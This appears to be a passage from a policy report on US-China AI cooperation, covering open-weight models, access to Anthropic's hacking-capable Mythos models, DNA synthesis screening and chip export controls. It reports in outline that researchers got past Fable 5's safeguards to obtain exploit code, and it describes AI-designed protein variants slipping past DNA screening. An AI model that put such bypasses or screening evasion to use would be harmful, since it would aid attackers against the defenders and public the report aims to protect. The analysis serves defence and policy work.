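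The US government accepts several of these arguments. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration wrote that open models have "geostrategic value", and Bessent said a year later that the government supports open-source AI. American developers publish weights too, and some of their models have been more popular than Moonshot's. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was downloaded from Hugging Face less than 5% as often in its first month as OpenAI's gpt-oss was in its own.

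The risk of publishing a model's weights depends largely on what the model adds to what criminals can already use. The Aur0ra hackers broke into companies with the help of a closed American model that was well behind the frontier, so K3 probably made hacking help easier to get rather than creating a new danger. Publishing the weights of a model that could complete the simulated attack seven times out of ten, or coach a beginner through making a virus, would be much harder to justify.

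### What a protocol could contain

MacCarthy and Schonander think it would be a mistake to use the talks to press China to restrict open models. Beijing would see such pressure as a way to hold back its companies, and the United States doesn't restrict its own open models. They would rather the two countries work together to make open models safer. According to the Center for American Progress, China's state broadcaster has suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm, but insists that any rules must apply equally to American companies.

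| Measure | Effect on criminals | Whether the other side can check it | Whether open release continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Indirect, by warning developers and defenders | Yes, by repeating the tests on the published weights | Yes |
| Threshold for withholding weights | Direct, for the most dangerous models | Yes, because publication is visible | Only below the threshold |
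| Safeguards that resist alteration | Makes misuse harder | Yes, by trying to remove them | Yes |
| Joint action against criminal users | Catches or deters some of them | Partly, from how each side answers requests | Yes |

Only the threshold would require developers to withhold any weights. The other three measures could go into a protocol now, as long as the protocol no longer promised to keep the models from non-state actors.

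**Testing before release.** Moonshot planned to release K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, which gave outside testers little time. The two governments could ask all developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 days, and to give testers access during that period. Each government could test its own country's models and exchange methods with the other. The tests should include a version of the model with its refusals removed, since criminals can use that version. CAISI didn't test such a version of GLM-5.2, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be. An advantage of open weights is that outsiders can download the model afterwards and check whether the developer reported its abilities honestly.

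**A threshold for withholding weights.** The governments would have to agree on a test, a threshold score and who would run the test. One possible rule would require developers to withhold any model that completes the simulated company attack in at least half its attempts. With only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40% would wrongly reach the threshold 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would wrongly fall below it 17% of the time. With 100 attempts, those errors would fall to about 3% and 2%. The extra 90 runs would cost only about $4,000 at GLM-5.2's prices.

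The political difficulty is greater. Leading American companies already keep their strongest models closed and sell access to them, whereas Chinese companies use open release to spread theirs. The same threshold would therefore burden Chinese companies more. A delay might be easier to accept than a ban. For example, a developer could hold back the weights for six months while companies used the hosted model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. A delay would help less in biology, where many weaknesses can't be fixed quickly. Beijing has given faint signs that it might consider limits. In a July speech, Xi Jinping promoted openness but also said AI must be secure and controllable, which some experts took as a hint that China might restrict open models if security problems arose.

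**Safeguards that resist alteration** would reduce the conflict between openness and safety, but MacCarthy and Schonander describe the security of open models as an unsolved technical problem. One approach is to leave dangerous biological material out of the training data, so that the finished model has less to reveal. This is less promising for hacking, which requires many of the same skills as ordinary programming. AISI thinks several methods used together could reduce the risk meaningfully, though none guarantees safety. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on keeping models under control. It argues that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the American methods into models that people use worldwide.

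**Joint action against criminal users.** Xiao considers countering misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. She suggests voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both governments consider unacceptable, and joint work against AI-enabled fraud. Police could act on such crimes whether the criminals used an open or a closed model. The two governments promised in 2015 to help each other investigate cybercrime, and could extend that promise to crimes involving AI. But evidence would be harder to find if a gang ran its own copy of K3, because Moonshot would have no chat logs to hand over. Investigators would have to rely on traces in the victims' networks and on the companies that rented out the servers. Many of those victims and companies are in allied countries, whose police would have to take part.

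Xiao thinks cooperation would also be easier if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The American rule on overseas computing took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

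## Allied access to models held back for security reasons

Anthropic could choose who used Claude Mythos because, unlike Moonshot with Kimi K3, it never published the model's weights. In April 2026 it announced the first version, Mythos Preview, and kept it off general sale because it was so good at hacking. Since then Anthropic and the US government have decided which defenders may use Mythos, and for much of the year they left out institutions in allied countries. No Chinese institution seems to have had access, although China runs much of the software that Mythos helps to repair.

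### Why Anthropic held the model back

A model that can find flaws in software can help owners fix them or criminals break in. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting such flaws, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model it wasn't selling.

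Anthropic then gave selected defenders a head start through *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, all American organizations whose software or services reach much of the world. About 50 partners in all searched their own code with Mythos Preview. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June.

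On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, which it did not name. Many of the organizations work in power, water, health care and communications. The company estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. The news aggregator Latent Space, in *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026), passed on a report from unnamed sources that the new members included NATO, the Korean companies Samsung and SK, and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This evidence is thin and doesn't show which institutions in those countries received the model.

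Anthropic's sales policy already ruled out Chinese members. The company doesn't serve customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or work with intelligence services.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, had safeguards that blocked most work on hacking. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted, and only a small group of Glasswing partners could use it.

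Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either version, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that its other models were unaffected, so Mythos Preview probably stayed in use. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 17 June, in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, that the American cyber defence agency had access to it.

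According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), the letter cited a risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them.

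Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if the result is right, the order denied Chinese intelligence only what it could get from a Chinese company. The government may have feared that the same trick would lead to more dangerous abilities, since Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, but Anthropic found no sign that it did.

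There was no agreed way to settle the matter, but Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, how much work it requires and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon method would score low on at least the first two.

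The order also depended on an unusually broad reading of the law. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over such remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. The department also used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner, so a Canadian hospital faced the same restriction as a Chinese army unit. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

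### What Washington restored

The government relaxed the order in two steps.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Switched off | Switched off |
| 26 June | Still off | About 100 approved US organizations |
| 1 July | Public again, worldwide | Approved US organizations only |

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organizations at around 100. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.

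Accounts of that decision differ because lifting the controls restored access for only some users. A one-line update on Anthropic's announcement says that access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "is now restored", and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) presumed that the European Union would regain access to Mythos. But the body of the announcement says that only a set of US organizations had Mythos 5 back, and that Anthropic was still working with the government to include the other American and foreign partners.

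Later evidence supports the narrower reading. British banks still lacked Mythos in mid-July. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute published a letter in September about the next version, Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, the letter said, no organization outside the United States had it. So foreign defenders remained without the newest Mythos for months after the order ended. The obstacle was now an informal arrangement between Anthropic and the US government, so an ally had no rule to challenge or licence to apply for.

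### What the allies lost

Anthropic's head for the UK said on 16 April that British banks would have Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Cyber Daily's *Japanese and UK banks look to OpenAI as Anthropic denies Mythos access* (2026) reports that British and Japanese banks were still waiting on 2 June, and that OpenAI was offering them GPT-5.5. Six weeks later, an adviser to the British government said the banks' lack of access showed that the country urgently needed its own AI capabilities, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. Much of this delay came before the June order, so Washington's export controls cannot explain all of it.

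The European Union had a clearer grievance because it negotiated for weeks, received an offer of access in early June and lost it within days. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argued that cutting off allies and their safety institutes did nothing to prepare the United States for a shared emergency, such as an AI-enabled financial crash, and weakened the evidence governments would need during such an emergency.

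The restrictions also affected American defenders. In *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 24 June that they had cut off parts of the US signals-intelligence agency. The same report mentions a Five Eyes warning that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence. At the time, the US order barred citizens of the other four Five Eyes members from using one of the most capable defensive models.

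In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the country's institute would again test the latest models. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* adds that two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible flaws in official systems. The renewed access was for testing and didn't give Mythos to banks or power companies.

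### The rules since October

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program and opened Mythos 5.1 to security teams that pass its checks. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) announces three levels of access, which also apply to Mythos 5.2, released in November. The conditions below come from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

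| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorized test attacks on power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | Organizations | Up to 25 |

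These levels depend on the applicant's work and security rather than its nationality. Anthropic accepts CHECK, a British government accreditation for testing firms, as evidence for Red Team access, which suggests that it expects applicants from abroad. But it reviews every Specialized application with the US government, so an allied company that tests power grids still depends on that government's opinion. Anthropic sets no target date for these decisions.

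Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The June order took effect within hours, so an ally that built its defences around Mythos would need a substitute ready.

The gap between Mythos and other models has narrowed and reopened. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a hacking test in which Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, an ordinary commercial model, scored 67.6% with its safeguards removed. Mythos 5.2 then scored 76.3%. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that an allied team using Opus 5.5 with lighter safeguards might have been about as well equipped in October as an American team using Mythos 5.1.

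### OpenAI's route to the allies

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, The Free Press Journal reported that month. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it planned to offer defenders less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

The programme has reached several allied institutions. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. OpenAI says only that NATO uses "advanced cybersecurity models", so it isn't clear whether the alliance has Astra's full abilities. NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) a month, which is a large volume but a poor measure of how much safer its networks are.

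The repairs are better evidence. ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the makers published fixes for all four. A wider review used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the Latvian company MikroTik's router software. The team then confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

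These arrangements are between a company and individual institutions, and the allies don't seem to have agreed on any common right of access. At the G7 summit in June, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for the most advanced models, but no agreement appears to have followed. The Five Eyes issued a warning, which gave no member a right to use another member's models. The US government could still interrupt OpenAI's arrangements as it interrupted Anthropic's. In June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

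### What each additional user adds

Giving another user access to a withheld model reduces risk only if someone repairs the software flaws it helps find. Someone must find a flaw, confirm it, tell whoever maintains the software, write and test a fix, and publish it. Everyone who runs the software must then install the fix. Until they do, their machines remain vulnerable to the flaw, whatever country they are in.

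Mythos is fastest at the first step in this chain, finding flaws. Booz Allen, an American contractor, said that one analyst used it to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team months. Some participants in the pilot programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July 2026, or about a thousand a day, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). But Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or what share of them have been repaired, and it expects checking them to become the bottleneck.

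The benefit of giving another user access therefore depends on whose code that user can fix. A router manufacturer with Mythos can protect everyone who owns its routers. A hospital that runs only other companies' software needs their fixes more than the model. A large bank falls between the two, because it writes many of its own programs and nobody outside the bank can search them for flaws. This is a good reason to admit allied banks, even if every major software company is already a member.

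Each organization given access also adds risk, because a thief might take over its account or an employee might use it to attack someone. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose each organization with direct access has a 0.1% chance of such misuse in a year, and that the chance is a hundred times smaller for one that receives only finished fixes and can't query the model. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one case in a year among *n* organizations with direct access is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

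| Organizations | Direct access | Fixes only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 200 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99% | 10% |

On these assumptions, some misuse is almost certain long before access reaches the "hundreds of thousands" of organizations and people that Anthropic thinks will eventually need such tools. But ordinary users don't receive the weights, so admitting a Japanese bank adds an account to monitor without creating another copy of the model.

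Anthropic has moved towards supplying finished results. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service in which Mythos 5 searches a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask it to write an attack, and a person must approve every fix. A thief could still use a list of unrepaired flaws, but only against systems that share that code.

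The US government has some grounds for treating foreign users as riskier. American investigators can search an American company more easily than a foreign one, and Chinese or Russian spies might find an allied contractor easier to penetrate. But nationality is a crude measure of that danger, and the safeguards Anthropic now requires for its higher levels, such as background checks and company-controlled devices, address it more directly.

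Delays in access also leave allies less time to prepare for attacks. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. British banks waited at least three months after Anthropic's promise in April. If attackers got an equivalent model in December, the earliest date in that forecast, the banks would have lost more than a third of their time to prepare.

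### Sharing fixes with China

China can get many of the fixes without access to the model, which is an example of best-shot protection. When a Glasswing partner repairs open-source software such as Linux, it publishes the new code, and a Chinese company can download it on the same day as an American one. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for this kind of work. Apple and Microsoft also send fixes for their products to customers in China. The Polish team's work on MikroTik protects every owner of an affected router who installs the update, including any in China.

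A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out the flaw. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 could help criminals do this. Organizations that install updates slowly may be in more danger the day after a fix comes out than the day before. Sending China's national computer emergency team the flaw's severity and a temporary workaround at the moment the fix is published would help Chinese users act faster, and would reveal little that the fix didn't.

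Earlier warning would be much harder to arrange. Software makers sometimes tell important customers about a flaw before a fix is ready, so that they can protect themselves, but a government given such a warning could use the flaw for spying in the meantime. Since September 2021, a Chinese regulation has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, and American critics fear that Chinese hackers benefit. Chinese officials could also reasonably suspect that Washington would keep the most useful flaws to itself. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos against adversaries, and a presidential order of 2 June set up a government clearinghouse for flaws in which Anthropic has promised to take part.

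Software written in China is the largest gap. Glasswing's partners search their own code and open-source code, so they won't repair a Chinese company's private programs, even when its cameras or routers are in use across Europe. Chinese developers can search those programs with Chinese models, which are weaker but improving. Western researchers who find a flaw in a Chinese product can report it to the manufacturer. According to invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026), signageOS, a Mythos user that manages 180,000 public screens, plans to report flaws to the makers of its hardware. The manufacturer would get the details it needs to fix the flaw but no access to Mythos. If the manufacturer is Chinese, the Chinese government would also learn of the flaw within two days, so the researcher would do best to send a proposed fix with the report.

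## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A person who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous virus still needs physical material to make it, and laboratories often buy such material from companies that manufacture DNA to order. By screening orders, these companies can stop a dangerous one whether the buyer used Claude, Kimi K3 or a textbook.

### How a supplier checks an order

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides. A customer sends the supplier a text file with the sequence, and the supplier builds the chain and ships it. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes the usual checks in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make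 the DNA. A university vaccine laboratory might therefore receive a sequence that the supplier would refuse to send to a stranger with no institution.

Many suppliers follow a common protocol through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but nobody enforces it. Screening costs money, delays some orders and loses some sales, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer. Gammack complains that one supplier's failure can undo everyone else's work, which makes this another weakest-link problem. A buyer who is refused can send the same order to a company in another country, which usually won't know about the refusal and may not be legally required to screen orders.

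*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists 2030 targets set by Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the world just reached both targets, and the 90% applied to the suppliers that screen, an order sent to a random supplier would be effectively screened 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who tried five suppliers would have an 81% chance (1 − 0.72⁵) of getting through at least once. If the first refusal led to a report that stopped the buyer, that chance would fall to 28%.

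Reporting a refused order therefore matters about as much as refusing it. The calculation also assumes that the buyer doesn't know which suppliers are lax. A buyer who knew would need to place only one order, so Sentinel recommends that policies and disclosures leave some uncertainty about which suppliers would fill such an order.

### The rules in late 2026

| Place | Measure | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
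|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy on DNA synthesis screening | Laboratories with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
| United States | Bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | S. 3741 would bind gene suppliers generally | Pending in Congress |
| United States | Health department guidance | Nobody | Recommendations only |
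| European Union | Biotech Act | Would bind sellers of certain high-risk products and synthesis machines | Proposed December 2025, still under debate in October 2026 |
| Britain | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| China | Biosecurity Law | Buyers of listed equipment and biological agents | In force since April 2021, but sets no procedure for screening DNA orders |

The American policy replaced a framework from 2024. Under the old rules, suppliers checked each stretch of 200 nucleotides with whatever software they chose, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). A stricter standard, due on 13 October 2026, would have required suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that eleven days before the deadline,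 the government still had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to detect them.

The White House issued the new policy on 5 November. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, describes its main requirements. Laboratories with federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

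The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from any supplier. A supplier that serves both kinds of customer may decide to screen them all, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, would close the gap by having the Commerce Department require gene suppliers to screen orders, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bills. NIST also has to write the standards and test the software, duties that remain "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money is certain, according to 王方's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), which cites a report in the journal Science.

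The European Union's proposal would go further in one respect, because it doesn't depend on who pays for the research. It would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, adds that a new advisory group would watch for emerging risks, including those from AI models in biology. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) argues for common rules on the grounds that divergent or absent national rules raise costs, put careful companies at a disadvantage and weaken prevention.

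Progress has been slow, partly because screening is a small part of a large law on medicines and clinical trials. Health ministers held only a first debate on the regulation on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that in October all parties on an Austrian parliamentary committee supported the act's aims, but Austria's federal states had warned against moving more powers to the Commission.

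Britain's guidance for suppliers and buyers is voluntary. China's Biosecurity Law requires buyers of listed equipment and biological agents to register their purchases so that officials can trace them. The law gives the government a basis for controlling equipment such as synthesis machines, but it doesn't specify which sequences suppliers should look for or how they should check customers. Screening therefore depends largely on individual companies. Some large suppliers with Chinese roots, including GenScript and BGI, have belonged to the international consortium.

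### AI-designed proteins and the 2025 repair

Screening software mostly checks whether an ordered sequence resembles one known to be dangerous. AI design tools can now propose a protein that may do the same job as a natural one but has a rather different sequence, which the software could miss. In October 2025 Science published a study of this weakness, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft with colleagues from DNA suppliers and screening companies.

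Researchers started with 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, and used freely available AI programs to generate more than 70,000 altered versions. They then ran the DNA sequences encoding these versions through four screening tools, which had been built to recognize natural sequences and didn't reliably detect the altered ones. Results varied so much between tools that a single detection rate would be misleading. After software updates, the tools caught on average about 97% of the versions that computer models rated most likely to keep their original function.

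About 3% of those versions still got through, and the tools missed a larger share of the versions that were less likely to work. The experiment took place entirely on computers, and the researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out. The 3% therefore measures how often the software missed those versions, not how many working toxins it missed.

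The researchers handled the weakness much as security companies handle a software flaw. They privately told suppliers, the makers of screening tools and US officials, worked with them on a fix, and published only after the companies had installed it. They also kept the most sensitive data out of the paper and had IBBIS, a biosecurity organization in Geneva, decide who could see it. This approach worked because a few organizations make the tools that many suppliers use, but the fix would not have reached a supplier that doesn't screen at all.

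A single repair to DNA screening won't last long. In August 2026, Science published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 functioning viruses that infect bacteria. Monrad and colleagues think the abilities of AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. A certificate that a supplier earned in 2025 would therefore be weak evidence of how well it screens orders now, and any common standard would have to include regular updates and new tests.

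### What Chinese and American scientists have agreed

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists show that experts from both countries can agree on principles. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, completed them in 2021, building on a code that China and Pakistan had proposed under the treaty banning biological weapons. The ten principles include considering how others might misuse one's work, managing risks at every stage of research and training students in biosecurity.

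The guidelines are voluntary. They matter mainly because Chinese and American experts agreed on one text while their governments were arguing over the origin of COVID-19. But the guidelines don't explain how to screen a DNA order, and a company can't programme a computer to apply a principle, so suppliers also need technical standards.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members include the American and Chinese national standards bodies, published a standard for synthetic genes in 2024 that includes screening. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. IBBIS offers a free screening tool, the industry consortium maintains its own protocol, and NIST is developing tests of how well screening software performs. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends that American rules align with the ISO standards.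 That would make it easier for China to adopt similar rules, since its officials could cite an international standard instead of an American one.

### A minimum common standard

The United States and China could each require every supplier on its territory to screen all orders of 50 or more nucleotides, verify the customer, keep records and report suspicious buyers to its own government. The rule would have to cover exports as well as domestic sales, because an attacker refused at home would try suppliers abroad.

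The 50-nucleotide threshold is much stricter than the earlier American threshold of 200, but Kevin Esvelt of MIT told Science that a determined person might still evade it by splitting purchases among suppliers. Monrad and colleagues conclude that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because laboratories have become better at joining short pieces. Governments would need to review the threshold often. Screening also can't stop every route to a dangerous pathogen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

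**Cost.** Screening software costs less than the staff who must review each match, since free tools exist. Checking for shorter sequences produces more false alarms, because harmless organisms can share them. A rule that covered every supplier would at least stop companies from competing by skipping screening, but screening would still cost small suppliers more relative to their sales.

**Customer privacy.** An order can reveal what a drug company is developing, and most flagged orders probably come from legitimate researchers. The American policy makes privacy harder to handle internationally, because the verified software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Beijing is unlikely to let Chinese suppliers report their customers to the FBI, and Chinese law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval.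 Having each supplier report to its own government would avoid this conflict. The two governments could then exchange only the names of buyers who failed to explain a dangerous order.

A laboratory with its own benchtop synthesizer doesn't need to order DNA from a supplier. Guidance in *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), already recommended that manufacturers screen sequences before the machine makes them. The November policy makes this a condition of sale to federally funded laboratories. The machine must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. But 王方 reports Gronvall's objection that the policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older ones but doesn't require them to. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing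 these machines, although Sentinel considers such full-time work necessary to meet its targets.

An independent body can audit a supplier's screening by placing test orders and recording which ones the supplier questions. It doesn't need to see the supplier's hazard list or show the supplier a government's list. Suppose it sends 30 orders that a good system should flag. A supplier that misses 10% of such orders would have a 4% chance of flagging all 30, while one that misses 1% would have a 74% chance. A few rounds of testing would therefore show which suppliers screen carefully.

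Researchers have shown that test orders can expose poor screening. With the FBI's approval, Esvelt and two colleagues sent disguised orders for pieces of the extinct 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. They reported the result in 2024, before the current American policy. The two governments would have to authorize cross-border tests in advance, or an American auditor ordering from a Chinese supplier could be mistaken for a criminal. They should also publish overall pass rates but keep the names of failing suppliers confidential while those suppliers fix their screening, because a public list would show attackers where to order.

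Cryptography can keep hazard lists secret during routine screening. SecureDNA, a free system that American, European and Chinese researchers designed together, scrambles both the customer's sequence and the hazard list, so a computer can look for matches without revealing either. The system can find only hazards and variants that experts have put on the list. The two governments would also have to decide who may add entries to a shared system, because each might want to include pathogens it would rather not name to the other.

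### Why there is no agreement yet

Screening DNA orders is a much smaller commitment than limiting AI models. It doesn't require developers to delay releases or withhold weights, and it doesn't affect who leads in AI. Both governments want to keep pathogens away from terrorists. Compliance can also be checked with test orders, while no equivalent test exists for secret training runs. Support is unusually broad in the United States, where heads of major AI companies and critics of AI signed the same open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to a repost by HEAL Security.

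The September statements on the US-China dialogue don't mention DNA, although American experts have suggested biological weapons as one of its subjects. The United States is in a weak position to ask China for a universal rule while its own private buyers remain exempt. Each government has also publicly questioned whether the other complies with the ban on biological weapons, and an official who believes those charges may think a shared hazard list would reveal what the other side fears.

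Commercial rivalry is another obstacle. Hopkins thinks American purchasing rules could spread screening abroad without diplomacy, because foreign suppliers would adopt it to reach the American market. A Chinese supplier that expects Washington to shut it out anyway has no such incentive. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) reports that the US government is due to publish its first list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December, and that in October the Treasury proposed to bar certain American investments in Chinese biotechnology. Washington could preserve the incentive by certifying any supplier that passes the tests and isn't on such a list, wherever it is based.

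The allies could add to that incentive. If the European Union and Britain required screening and accepted the same test results as the United States, a supplier that passed once could sell in all three markets, and a buyer refused in one would face equally strict screening in the others. If each set its own tests, suppliers would have to pay for repeated testing, and Chinese companies would have less reason to take part. The European regulation can still be amended, so the EU could add a provision accepting shared test results before the regulation is adopted.

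## Chip export controls and the allies that enforce them

The United States wants China's cooperation against people who would misuse AI, but since 2022 it has also used export controls to try to limit China's access to the chips that train and run the most capable models. Chinese officials raised those controls at the first AI talks in Geneva. The controls depend on allies because no country makes an advanced AI chip by itself.

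### Who can block what

The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the smallest circuits using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells, and light-sensitive chemicals, which come mostly from Japan. A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of that memory.

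| Country | Main contribution | What its government can block |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | New machines, and repairs to those already sold |
| Japan | Chemicals, and machines for coating and etching | Supplies to Chinese chip factories |
| Taiwan | Fabrication | Production for Chinese chip designers |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Memory for Chinese AI chips |
| United States | Designs, design software and some factory machines | Finished chips, and many foreign goods made with American technology |

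A country can block sales of a product on its own if no other country supplies it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed the sale of one to a Chinese customer in 2018 but let the licence lapse under American pressure. ASML never shipped the machine, and Chinese factories have had to use older methods. Both American and Japanese companies make etching machines, so if only the United States blocked sales, the orders would go to Japanese companies.

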